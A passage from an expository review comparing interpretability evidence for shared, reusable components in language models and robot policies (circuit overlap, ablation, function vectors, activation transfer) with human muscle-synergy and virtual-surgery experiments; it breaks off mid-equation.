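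If removing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 50 points, and removing any one of the other circuits lowered it by 20, the gap would be 30 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani call their consistency score "Reuse", but it compares only examples of the same task. A score of 88.6 percent therefore does not mean that different tasks share 88.6 percent of their components. Circuits chosen at random would score almost zero, because no component would appear in half of them. The neurons recurred more often than chance would predict, but most of the important ones still changed from one example to the next.

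Most component circuits were necessary for their tasks, with Boolean logic the main exception. But removing another task's circuit usually did about as much damage, even when the tasks were as different as addition and answering knowledge questions. By contrast, removing a task's own neuron circuit hurt performance far more than removing another task's, except in the name task, where removing its own circuit did not reduce accuracy.

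The researchers also split each pair of component circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task. Removing the shared parts harmed performance the most in every task except addition. Addition's exclusive parts were specialised, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95 percent in addition and by 25 percent in the other tasks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. These components resemble the image processing that every task needs in the robot example. They may well do the same job each time, but finding them in the circuits for two tasks would not show that the tasks share a particular skill.

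Li and Subramani therefore question whether overlapping circuits, including those found by Merullo and colleagues, reflect a shared algorithm. The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues' result than against overlap in general, because they traced paths only between attention heads, so feed-forward blocks did not contribute to the 78 percent overlap. They also correctly predicted the effect of changing the heads.

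Neurons specific to one task also do not show that the network solves each task separately. Two tasks might use different neurons because each has its own copy of the same routine, or because the tasks involve different words and numbers. Using a finer unit of analysis did not solve this problem. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

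### When two methods find different circuits

The most worrying result in the same study is that changing the method of finding circuits changed their components more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For components, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If the circuits were equal in size, the two methods would share about 37 percent of their components on the same task, and the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks would share about 72 percent.

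The second figure is probably due in part to which components EAP-IG selects. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of its circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks, and the circuit for one example contains about 23 components. Two circuits with 22 blocks each would have to share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks. Similar unavoidable overlap limited the comparison of components in Arnold's 39-muscle hand.

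Synergies also depend on the method of analysis, but Bizzi and Cheung could argue that most factorization algorithms perform comparably. The two circuit methods, RelP and EAP-IG, agree less than that. If one laboratory mapped a robot's door circuit with RelP and another mapped its drawer circuit with EAP-IG, the difference in methods alone might explain a low overlap. A high overlap might also be misleading if both laboratories used EAP-IG, because it could come from that method's tendency to select feed-forward blocks.

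Researchers can avoid comparing two lists by identifying parts on one task and removing the same parts during another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They chose eight attention heads that affected the model's answers when the numbers of two symbols in a prompt changed. They then removed these heads while the model read 16 written reports and judged which of two claims had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers. The same heads evidently matter in both tasks, although the drop is modest and does not show that the heads do any counting.

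Conversely, two tasks can have few important components in common, yet removing those important for one can considerably damage the other. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that models that process images and text had mostly different attention heads for locating objects and for judging their spatial relations. Yet removing the heads for locating objects also caused a large drop in accuracy on spatial relations. The paper attributes this to both tasks depending on the same internal representation of the objects. Comparing lists of the most important heads for each task would not have revealed this dependence.

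### Does a shared head do the same job?

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested whether the same attention heads work in the same way when only the task changes. The prompts described a small graph by stating which arrows between A, B and C were present. One task was to decide whether the graph had a path from A to B to C, and another was to decide whether it had a direct arrow from A to C, so the question could change while the graph stayed the same.

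In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers shifted an attention head's output by a fixed amount in either direction and measured how later parts of the model responded. The response depended on the question the model was given. In the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reversed the sign of its weak influence on another.

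They then asked Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B about one arrow and, without changing the words of the prompt, edited the activations in an early layer so that the model answered about a second arrow. Each model switched its answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers. Random edits of the same kind changed no answers. They also measured how much of the response to the graph in two later heads came from each arrow. The second arrow's share rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

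The heads may still have the same function in both tasks if they read whichever fact the question is about, just as a grasping routine can close on whichever handle the arm has found. Their altered influence on later heads is a stronger challenge to the claim of reuse, which requires that changing a part have the same predicted effect in each task.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested this prediction. They pushed one head in known directions and used the responses to build a table that predicts how a later head will react. They made one table before the early edit and another after it. They then changed the first head in a new way and used the tables to predict the later head's response. In Gemma, the table for the current task gave 53.6 percent less squared error than the average of the two tables. In Qwen, it gave only 5.0 percent less.

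By this measure, Qwen's heads came much closer to reuse than Gemma's. But the tables came from the same prompts as the predictions, so the experiment does not show how well the tables would work on new graphs. Neither of the two heads had much effect on the answer by itself. Restoring either one to its activity before the edit reversed less than 2 percent of the edit's effect, so most of the change must have passed through other parts of the model.

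### Ablating robot policies

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran ablations on several VLAs in simulated manipulation tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

The damage varied greatly with the design of the policy. A policy called X-VLA had success rates of 88 to 99 percent across four sets of tasks, and setting any single layer to zero reduced all four rates to zero. In a smaller policy called SmolVLA, zeroing a layer in the part that produces movements lowered average success only from 75 to 71 percent on one set, but from 41 to 19 percent on another with longer tasks. If removing a layer stops the robot from doing anything, the layer is necessary for every task, but this doesn't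 show that it contains a reusable skill.

Smaller ablations had the opposite problem. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the policies and removed features one at a time. Depending on the policy, the removal had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of feature-task combinations. The team suggests that several features carry the same information. If so, removing one feature could leave performance on both the door and drawer tasks unharmed, even if the two tasks used exactly the same features.

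*Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) controls better for general damage. World-action models are robot policies that also predict video, and the researchers selected two kinds of attention head that process the video. On every new task they tried, removing either kind harmed manipulation substantially more than removing the same number of random heads. They repeated the comparison on four other public models, using tasks from the models' training, and the size of the effect depended on how each model used video to choose its actions. The selected heads therefore matter across tasks, but we can't tell from a lower success rate whether the robot made the same mistake in each task.

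Some interventions target the flow of information instead of a component. *VLA-Trace* (2026) stopped a policy's action-producing parts from attending to either the image or the instruction. This can show which source of information a movement depends on, but not whether two movements share a routine.

Few of these robot experiments compare what an intervention does in different tasks. Grant and colleagues moved activations from one task to another, but none of the six earlier studies they list that edited the internals of VLAs did so. Soligo and colleagues studied single-task reinforcement learning policies, which do not allow a comparison across tasks.

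A more direct ablation test for the robot arm would first use patching to find the parts of the network that affect how tightly the gripper closes on a door handle. The researcher would then remove those parts while the arm opened drawers and pressed buttons, and record the gripper's force as well as the success rate. To check for duplication, the researcher could learn a mask of the weights that are enough for gripping doors, remove those weights, and test whether the arm can still grip drawers. The mask should exclude the last layer, because both tasks have to use the same motors and so would share weights there even if the network had learned to grasp separately for each task.

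## Moving and combining internal states across tasks

Ablation can show that two tasks need the same part of a network, but the resulting failures reveal little about what that part does. A more demanding test is to predict a specific new behaviour, which damage to the network is unlikely to produce by accident. Suppose a researcher records a robot policy's internal state while the arm grips a door handle firmly, and again while it grips the handle gently. Subtracting the first state from the second gives an estimate of how the network represents a gentle grip. If the drawer task uses the same representation, adding this difference while the arm opens a drawer should loosen its grip without altering the pull.

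The test can also combine changes. If the network represents grip strength and pulling speed separately, adding a change for each should make the arm pull gently and slowly, even if it never did both together in the recordings. Addition by itself is weak evidence, since the forces from separately stimulated muscles in a frog's leg also add. The evidence is more convincing when the changes come from other tasks.

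Even then, two tasks may share a signal without sharing the mechanism that responds to it. For example, each task could have its own copy of a grasping routine, and the transfer would still succeed if both copies responded to the same "gentle" signal.

### Function vectors

Language models provided the first well-known version of this test. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", followed by a new word. They then extracted a list of numbers for each task, called a function vector:

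1. Average each attention head's output over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
3. Repeat this for every head and task, and choose the heads with the largest average effect.
4. Add together the chosen heads' average outputs for one task.

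In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the function vectors for every task came from the same ten heads. When the prompt contained only the new word, adding the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. These figures count only words that the model got right with ten examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restored. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the original examples.

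To test combinations, Todd and colleagues used lists of words. They built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list from three others:

last capital = first capital + last copy − first copy

"First copy" repeats the first item, and "last copy" repeats the last. The subtraction should leave the instruction to name a capital, together with the instruction to use the last item. Results for four of the eight combined tasks show how uneven the method was:

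| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Vector from examples of this task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector beat ten examples on only three of the eight tasks. But it beat the vector taken from examples of the same task on every task except French, so the main limit may be how much any single vector can do. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this with a mathematical argument that one added vector can produce only a very simple kind of mapping. In its experiments, such vectors failed when a task combined a mapping with its inverse, although they worked for each direction separately.

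Function vectors also depend on the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they were nearly at right angles. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to give the opposite of "salty" in English. A vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples favoured French words instead, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

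Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, although function vectors generally had larger effects in a familiar format. In all four models tested, the five heads that best met this criterion did not overlap with the five that had the strongest causal effect. A researcher who tested only the most influential heads could therefore miss a representation that several formats share.

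### Instructions and examples

People can also ask for the same task by describing it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared written instructions with examples on 17 simple tasks. They converted each attention head's output into the words it most favoured and looked for heads whose words described the task, which they called lexical task heads. If the task was naming a capital, such a head would favour "city" instead of an answer such as "Tokyo".

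On average, 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appeared with both kinds of prompt. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, while similar tasks shared many. Some of the sharing between tasks follows from how the heads were defined. The researchers chose a list of words for each task, and the lists for finding a park's country and a landmark's country were almost identical. The definition was also lenient, because a head qualified if one of its top ten words was on the task's list in at least 10 percent of the prompts.

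The evidence from moving activations is stronger. Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average activations from one kind of prompt into a prompt that contained only a country's name. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, such as naming a currency, did not. The heads therefore carry a similar signal however the user asks for the task. They accounted for only part of performance, between 10 and 90 percent depending on the task.

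One head favoured words for cities when the model had to name a capital and words for companies when it had to name a product's maker. Like the heads that Mohapatra and Bassett studied, it may still do one general job, in this case passing on what kind of answer the task requires.

### The same program in ten languages

Programmers can write the same computation in several languages, which makes it easier to separate what two tasks share from how they differ. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether language models represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in.

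They first looked for a place where a model stores the whole task. Each prompt contained a description of a program, followed by the same suffix. The keys and values that a transformer stores for the suffix can contain information copied from the description. After the model had processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description and asked for the program. They screened 26 models on 310 problems (31 tasks in each of ten languages) and required every program to pass six tests. The best coding models still solved many of the problems, so their suffixes must have stored much of the necessary information.

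Christensen and colleagues proposed that this stored state, Z, is roughly a sum:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(function) + Z_L(language) + Z_S(strategy)

Z₀ is common to all the tasks, and the strategy is either a loop or recursion, in which a function calls itself. If the sum is accurate, subtracting one Java state from another removes everything that the two have in common:

Z(product, Java) − Z(sum, Java) ≈ Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum)

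The right-hand side does not mention Java, so the same change should work in any language. To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits in Rust into a request for their product, the researchers averaged this difference over other languages and added it to the Rust state. They ran three tests:

- Transport replaces one function with another and keeps the language.
- Installation adds a function to a prompt that specifies only a language.
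- Composition starts from a prompt that specifies neither, then adds separately estimated changes for both.

They also ran versions that changed the language or the strategy. The main tests used the three models that did best in the screen (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B) and RWKV-7, a recurrent network. Changes in function and language that the researchers had estimated in other settings generally worked almost as well as changes estimated in the same setting. Combining function and language also largely worked, but adding strategy was much harder.

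The control, Pythia-6.9B, had little training on code and showed no comparable transfer, so the edits do not work in every language model. But Pythia is weak at programming, so its failure does not show how a model that programs well but represents each language separately would behave.

These tests were also fairly easy. All four functions performed simple calculations on the digits of a number, and the descriptions used to estimate the changes had the same wording as those used to test them. Changing the wording lowered the success rate, but most of the edits still worked. Each combination of model and test had 36 trials, or 72 if it involved strategy.

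### From one example to another language

Christensen and colleagues ran two further, more demanding tests of the stored state. In the first, they showed the model a single program in one language, moved the resulting suffix state into a prompt with no example, and asked for the program in another language. In the second, they estimated a modification, such as squaring each digit before adding, and applied it to a different function, in a different language and with different wording.

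| Model | State retained the example's function | Moved state worked in the new language | Modification worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 of 360 | 263 of 282 | 48 of 160 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 of 360 | 248 of 260 | 71 of 160 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 of 360 | 173 of 177 | 88 of 160 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 of 360 | 307 of 307 | 111 of 160 |

The high success rates for moved states include only cases where the state had already proved sufficient. Across all 360 cases, the success rate ranges from 48 percent for Qwen to 85 percent for RWKV-7. Still, the models rarely failed when the state contained the function, and they never wrote the right program without it.

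The modifications are a better test of reusable parts because they divide a function into a basic calculation and a change to it. They worked less often, but random changes and the wrong modifications never produced the target. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program visibly included the modification but applied it incorrectly.

Averaging states from several languages sometimes removed part of the function. One invented algorithm, "kanex", adds 1 to each digit before summing. In Gemma-4-31B, the average kanex state produced an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, while a state from a single example usually produced the correct program. The model seems to have represented the familiar digit sum more consistently across languages than the unusual step of adding 1.

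Language and strategy were not fully separate either. When the researchers used a state from Haskell to change the strategy of a Java program, the result was valid Java that resembled a Haskell programmer's code. The simple sum therefore leaves out some interaction between language and strategy.

Christensen and colleagues also tested whether learning in one programming language changes behaviour in others. They trained models on nine Python examples of an invented algorithm, made from three descriptions and three implementations. The capable models could then write each algorithm in more than one other language, but not in all. Pythia learned the Python version but did not transfer it.

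This is some evidence that the languages share machinery as well as a signal, because nobody trained the other languages directly. But the algorithms were simple. "Vantril", for example, counts the distinct digits in a number. A model that could already do this in every language would only have to learn the new name, and could still use a separate routine in each language.

### When the state is somewhere else

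To study why shared representations might form, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data with three "functions" and eight "languages". Each function was a rule for generating strings of symbols. In one, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. The language determined which tokens represented the symbols. All the languages used the same tokens 80 percent of the time and their own tokens otherwise. The data also contained runs of blanks, which carried no information about the function or the language.

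One set of models could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while the other used dense attention, which covers the whole sequence. Both sets predicted the next token almost as well as possible. The researchers then gave the models 36 tokens of evidence followed by four blanks, blocked attention to the evidence, and added changes in function and language, each estimated separately, to the blanks' stored state. The models with the short window passed the composition test in 99 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for those with dense attention.

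The second result does not show that the dense models had separate representations for each language. When the researchers gave these models the correct evidence and then blocked it, without editing anything, the models passed only 8 percent of the time. The blanks contained almost nothing about the task, so there was no useful state there to change. A dense model can attend to the evidence whenever it needs it, so it does not need to copy the information into the blanks, whereas a short-window model has to pass the information along before the evidence leaves its window. The dense models may have a shared representation at another position, which this test could not detect.

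The two sets of models also differed in depth, with eight layers in the short-window models and four in the dense ones, so the window may not explain the whole difference. The short-window models also don't show that shared data always leads to reuse, because they may have had too little room for duplicates. The researchers estimated that representing the functions once would take about 20 dimensions and that a separate copy for each language would take about 200, but the models' running list had only 64 numbers per token. Repeating the experiment with a much wider network would be useful, since spare capacity seemed to encourage duplication in Csordás and colleagues' networks.

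The same problem affects the large models. Christensen and colleagues chose their main models because all of them stored usable information at the suffix, and then chose four of the 31 tasks that these models could do with the description blocked. Most of the same edits failed on Mistral-Small-3.2. They rightly do not conclude that Mistral has no reusable representations. But because they selected models and tasks in this way, their success rates can't be used to estimate how common such representations are among language models or programming tasks. The models that did well in the screen tended to have limited attention windows or recurrent memory, so the method may favour designs that have to summarise a prompt as they go.

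### Moving states in robot policies

The robot experiment closest to the composition test is in Li (2025), *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, which used π₀, a vision-language-action model. For each task, Li averaged the model's activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations. With a blank instruction, π₀ succeeded in 16 to 28 percent of attempts, depending on the set of tasks. Adding the average activations raised this to between 81 and 94 percent.

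Li then tried 20 new tasks that joined the beginning of one familiar task to the end of another. For example, π₀ had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, and now had to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. If T₁ and T₂ are the average activations for the two familiar tasks, and h is the current activation, the edit was

new h = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

α rises from 0 to 1 as the robot moves, so the edit first gives more weight to the beginning of task 1 and later to the end of task 2.

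| Method | Success on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| Instruction for the new task only | 9% |
| Instruction for the new task, with blended activations | 83% |
| Blank instruction, with blended activations | 25% |
| Instruction for task 1, then for task 2 | 69% |

The last row suggests that most of the improvement came from prompting two familiar behaviours in the right order, because switching the written instruction did nearly as well without any editing. The policy could use parts of its old behaviour in a new sequence, but this does not show that the two familiar tasks shared an internal routine.

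The parts were also closer to "pick up whatever is in this place" than to the more general "pick up the cream cheese". When Li put orange juice where a wine bottle used to stand, activations from the wine-bottle task made the robot pick up the juice, even though the bottle was still within reach. When Li moved the target objects to unfamiliar places in another set of tasks, π₀ and three other models failed every time.

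Grant and colleagues found the same dependence on location when they recorded a policy's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations during a second. In a newer model, π₀.₅, the arm followed the path from the first task in 99.6 percent of episodes and completed the second task in 2.6 percent. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the replaced activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, whereas the unedited policy went to the object.

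The transfer succeeded, but it carried over a movement to fixed coordinates, whereas a reusable grasping skill would have adjusted to the object's new position. The test could hardly have revealed such a skill, because the researchers replaced activations at every moment in the last two of the 18 layers that produce actions, which is close to replaying the recorded motor commands. Grant and colleagues came closer to installation with an edit earlier in the model. They changed activations at the position of the instruction, which restored the robot's choice of goal in four of five models when no instruction was given. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it.

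Transfer can also fail when the edit to the internal state is based on a general concept instead of a task. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes an attempt to make π₀.₅ approach red or yellow chips by adding directions associated with the words for those colours. Over ten runs per condition, the effect overlapped with that of random directions, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. The policy could evidently distinguish the colours, so the edit may have used the wrong directions or been applied in the wrong place.

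None of these robot experiments estimates a change in one aspect of a skill, such as grip strength, and applies it in another task. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that phases of a task, such as reaching and carrying, occupy separate regions of a policy's activations. Those regions might be a place to try this. A researcher could add the gentle-grip change in those regions, with the drawer in an unfamiliar position. If the grip loosened and the arm still reached the handle, a memorised path could not explain the result.

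## Testing what is easy and hard to learn

Physiologists can change what each muscle does and measure how long a person takes to adapt, although they cannot overwrite the person's internal state as researchers can overwrite a policy's. *Modularity for Sensorimotor Control* (d'Avella and Pai, 2010) proposed measuring adaptation in this way to test whether synergies are part of the controller or only describe its output.

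d'Avella and Pai predict that a controller made of synergies should adapt quickly to a change it can handle by combining its old synergies in new proportions, and slowly to one that requires new synergies. A controller that sets every muscle separately should adapt to both changes at a similar rate, if both require similar adjustments to the muscles. The prediction depends on synergies changing more slowly than the strengths that combine them. d'Avella and Pai think this is reasonable because a synergy would capture regularities of the body, which changes slowly, whereas people can pick up new skills quickly.

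### Four muscles and three synergies

Suppose muscles 1 to 4 pull a hand right, up, left and down, respectively, and the controller has the synergies (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The first synergy always contracts muscles 1 and 2 equally. The table gives the force from each muscle and synergy as (rightward, upward), before and after two possible changes.

| | Before | Compatible change | Incompatible change |
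|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Muscle 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Muscle 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Muscle 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Synergy (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Synergy (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Synergy (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The compatible change rotates every pull by 90 degrees, and the controller can adapt to it without changing its synergies. To push straight up, the controller used to set its three strengths to 1, 1 and 0, and now it has to set them to 1, 0 and 1.

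After the incompatible change, every synergy pulls along the same horizontal line, so no choice of strengths can push the hand up. Muscles 1 and 3 together could still push it up, because (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1), but the controller cannot contract muscle 1 without muscle 2. Learning this combination before the change would not have helped, because muscles 1 and 3 then pulled in opposite directions and cancelled out.

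d'Avella and Pai simulated a similar four-muscle system with two small neural networks. One converted a target force into three synergy strengths and then into muscle activity, while the other computed muscle activity directly. The direct network learned to cope with both kinds of change equally quickly, whereas the modular network was much slower after the incompatible one. However, the researchers had built the synergies into the modular network and set their learning rate 100 times lower than that of the other weights. The simulation therefore illustrates the prediction but gives no evidence that real modules are slow to change.

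### Virtual surgery on people

Berger, Gentner and colleagues (2013) carried out the test on eight people in *Differences in adaptation rates after virtual surgeries provide direct evidence for modularity*. Participants pushed with the arm held still, and the activity of their muscles moved a cursor towards one of eight targets. As in the experiment by de Rugy and colleagues, the researchers estimated a table H that converts muscle activity m into force. They could then change the effect of every muscle by inserting a second table, T:

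f = HTm

This is a virtual surgery, a change in how muscle activity moves the cursor. It resembles moving several tendons to new attachments, but the researchers can undo it immediately.

The compatible surgery rotates one muscle pattern that the synergies can produce into another that they can also produce (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026, *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*). The incompatible surgery rotates such a pattern into one that the synergies cannot produce and that previously had no effect on the force, like contracting muscles 1 and 3 together in the example.

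An incompatible surgery might also be harder for a reason unrelated to synergies, such as requiring larger changes in muscle activity. To guard against this, Berger and colleagues matched the surgeries on an index of difficulty:

difficulty = sum over muscles and targets of |m − m′|

Here m is the muscle activity that reaches a target with the least effort before the surgery, and m′ is the equivalent afterwards. The calculation ignores synergies, so it estimates how much a controller without them would have to change. In the four-muscle example, with one target in each direction, the index is 8 for the compatible change and 7 for the incompatible one. By this measure, the incompatible change would be slightly easier for a controller that set each muscle separately.

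The participants found the incompatible surgery harder to learn. Over 36 rounds of the eight targets, their error in the cursor's initial direction fell more slowly than it did after the compatible surgery. The original synergies also reproduced the participants' muscle activity less accurately, and the decline was larger after the incompatible surgery, as one would expect if people were learning new patterns. When the researchers restored the normal mapping, participants made larger errors in the opposite direction after the compatible surgery, which suggests that they had adapted to it more automatically.

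The Sensorimotor Systems Lab's *Synergies and Modularity in Human Sensorimotor Control* (2013) calls the result direct evidence that synergies are key elements of a modular architecture. It is more direct evidence than a good factorization. If synergies only described the output of a controller that could set every muscle freely, there would be no obvious reason for them to predict which surgery people would find hard.

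But Loeb's theory of stored programs predicts much the same result. If people store whole programs instead of synergies, they should also be slow to learn an incompatible surgery, because mixing familiar muscle patterns can't produce the new patterns it requires. The experiment is evidence against a controller that can set each muscle freely, but it doesn't show what the nervous system stores. It also tested only one task, so it can't show that two tasks use the same synergies.

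### More time to explore

If synergies were fixed, extra practice would not help with an incompatible surgery. In *Task space exploration improves adaptation after incompatible virtual surgeries*, Berger, Borzelli and d'Avella (2022) gave participants more time to reach each target, and performance after incompatible surgeries improved. Berger and d'Avella (2024) later summarized this work in *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke*, concluding that synergies are not hard-wired and that people can learn new ones with enough practice.

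Dal'Bello and colleagues report that participants with more time improved faster at correcting the cursor during a movement than at starting it in the right direction. They also took longer to react than after compatible surgeries, so some may have been working out a deliberate strategy. A person who learns to steer a cursor slowly to the target has not necessarily formed a new synergy that they can use automatically.

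Changes in the muscle patterns provide better evidence of new synergies. During practice, synergies extracted from the participants' activity became better at producing forces in the directions that the incompatible surgery had put out of reach, and worse at covering the original range of forces. Some of the new patterns persisted after people returned to the normal mapping, and even during a later compatible surgery, which is longer than one would expect of a temporary correction.

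New patterns may not require a change to individual muscles, though. In *Changes in muscle synergy structure and activation patterns underlie force field adaptation*, Herzog, Berger and colleagues studied people adapting to a force that pushed on the moving hand. They found changes both in the synergies and in how strongly the synergies were activated. So if old synergies fit new activity less well, that doesn't show that they couldn't have produced the movement the task required. To show that, researchers need to compare compatible and incompatible surgeries.

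### What the synergies leave out

A surgery may not be fully incompatible if the researcher's list of synergies is incomplete. Suppose a factorization explains 90 percent of the variance and the researcher treats the other 10 percent as noise. The surgery will make all the extracted synergies pull along one line, but the residual activity may still move the cursor in other directions.

Barradas, Kutch and colleagues (2019), in *When 90% of the variance is not enough*, tested this with 15 people, ten arm muscles and eight targets. They extracted three to five synergies per person and designed two surgeries, which they called easy and hard. Both were incompatible, and each synergy produced exactly the same force under both. But the easy surgery kept the individual muscles' pulls as close as possible to their original directions, while the hard surgery turned them as far away as possible.

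In the first eight trials, the cursor set off an average of 81.4 degrees away from the target after the hard surgery and 54.5 degrees after the easy one. The two errors should have been similar if the participants' muscle activity had consisted of the extracted synergies plus noise. These averages leave out the two targets that lay on the line of the synergies' forces. For the other six, a controller that could push only along that line would have an average error of at least 60 degrees, since four were 45 degrees from the line and two were at right angles to it. The average error after the easy surgery was below this minimum by little more than its standard error.

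Barradas and colleagues then separated the participants' earlier muscle activity into its synergy part and its residual, and calculated how each surgery would affect each part. The hard surgery rotated the force from the residual by an average of 114 degrees, compared with 4 degrees for the easy one. When they shuffled the residuals among trials, the predicted errors for the two surgeries no longer differed significantly. If the residual had been random noise, shuffling would not have removed the difference, so the residual must have been related to the target.

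Adding synergies reduced the problem only gradually. In calculations from the same recordings, the predicted errors for easy and hard surgeries still differed significantly with eight synergies, which explained 98 percent of the variance in ten muscles.

This weakens the original experiment because Berger and colleagues matched the surgeries on the total change in muscle activity, but not on their effect on the residual. If the incompatible surgeries disrupted the residual more, activity outside the synergies could explain some of the difference between the surgeries. Dal'Bello and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why people adapted more easily to forces that acted directly on the cursor than to compatible surgeries, even though the old synergies were in theory enough for both.

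The residual may not be essential in ordinary conditions. Berger and d'Avella describe an experiment in which the cursor responded only to the part of the muscle activity that matched a person's synergies. People performed about as well as when all their muscle activity moved the cursor, even though nobody told them about the switch. This experiment is a human counterpart of control-subspace inactivation, and people did much better in it than most of the simulated policies did under inactivation. The two findings are compatible because removing a small force is less disruptive than turning it in the wrong direction.

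Barradas and colleagues measured errors immediately after each surgery, before much learning, so they do not show that the slow learning in the original experiment was an artifact. They also can't tell whether the residual came from additional synergies, separate control of single muscles, or synergies that do not simply add. The result mainly shows that a prediction about synergies may fail because the researcher's list of synergies is inadequate, and that two surgeries are comparable only if they affect the residual similarly.

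### Equal changes can be unequal to learn

Another possible confound is the learning process itself. Barradas, Koike and Schweighofer (2022), in *Theoretical limits on the speed of learning inverse models*, analysed a learner that repeatedly makes small adjustments in the direction that reduces its error. If one kind of error shrinks much faster than another, steps large enough to correct the slow one quickly will overshoot on the fast one. The learner therefore has to keep its steps small, and the slow error persists. Their experiment confirmed that people learned faster in tasks where errors in different directions could be corrected at more similar rates.

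The four-muscle example shows why the index of difficulty doesn't cover this. If e is the current error in force, one adjustment to separately controlled muscles changes it to

e − ηHHᵀe

where η is the step size. (This ignores the fact that muscle activity cannot go below zero.) Before the changes, and after the compatible one, HHᵀ multiplies errors in every direction by 2. After the incompatible change, it multiplies horizontal errors by 4 and vertical errors by 2. The largest safe step is then half as big, so a learner working near its limit would correct vertical errors half as fast. This controller has no synergies, and the index had rated the incompatible change as slightly easier.

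For a controller that can change only the strengths of its synergies, HW replaces H. The corresponding numbers are 3 and 1 both before the changes and after the compatible change. After the incompatible change they are 6 and 0, so the controller would never correct a vertical error.

In the real experiment, the problem itself may not have made compatible surgeries easier to learn. Dal'Bello and colleagues describe a 2023 version of the analysis in which a simulated controller without modules could learn incompatible surgeries slightly faster than compatible ones, while a modular controller learned the incompatible ones more slowly. That supports Berger and colleagues' interpretation, although the simulated controllers already had information about how each surgery had changed the effects of their muscles, which people have to discover.

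### A learner that has to discover its own body

Dal'Bello and colleagues built a model without that assumption. It can change its synergies, the strengths with which it recruits them, and its estimate of what each muscle does. For a target force f*, the model's muscle activity is

m = Wc, where c = ZΦ(f*)

Φ(f*) is a list of 121 numbers that represents the target's position, and Z converts it into synergy strengths. If e is the difference between the force produced and the target force, the main updates after each attempt are

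change in Z = −η_Z WᵀĤᵀe Φ(f*)ᵀ

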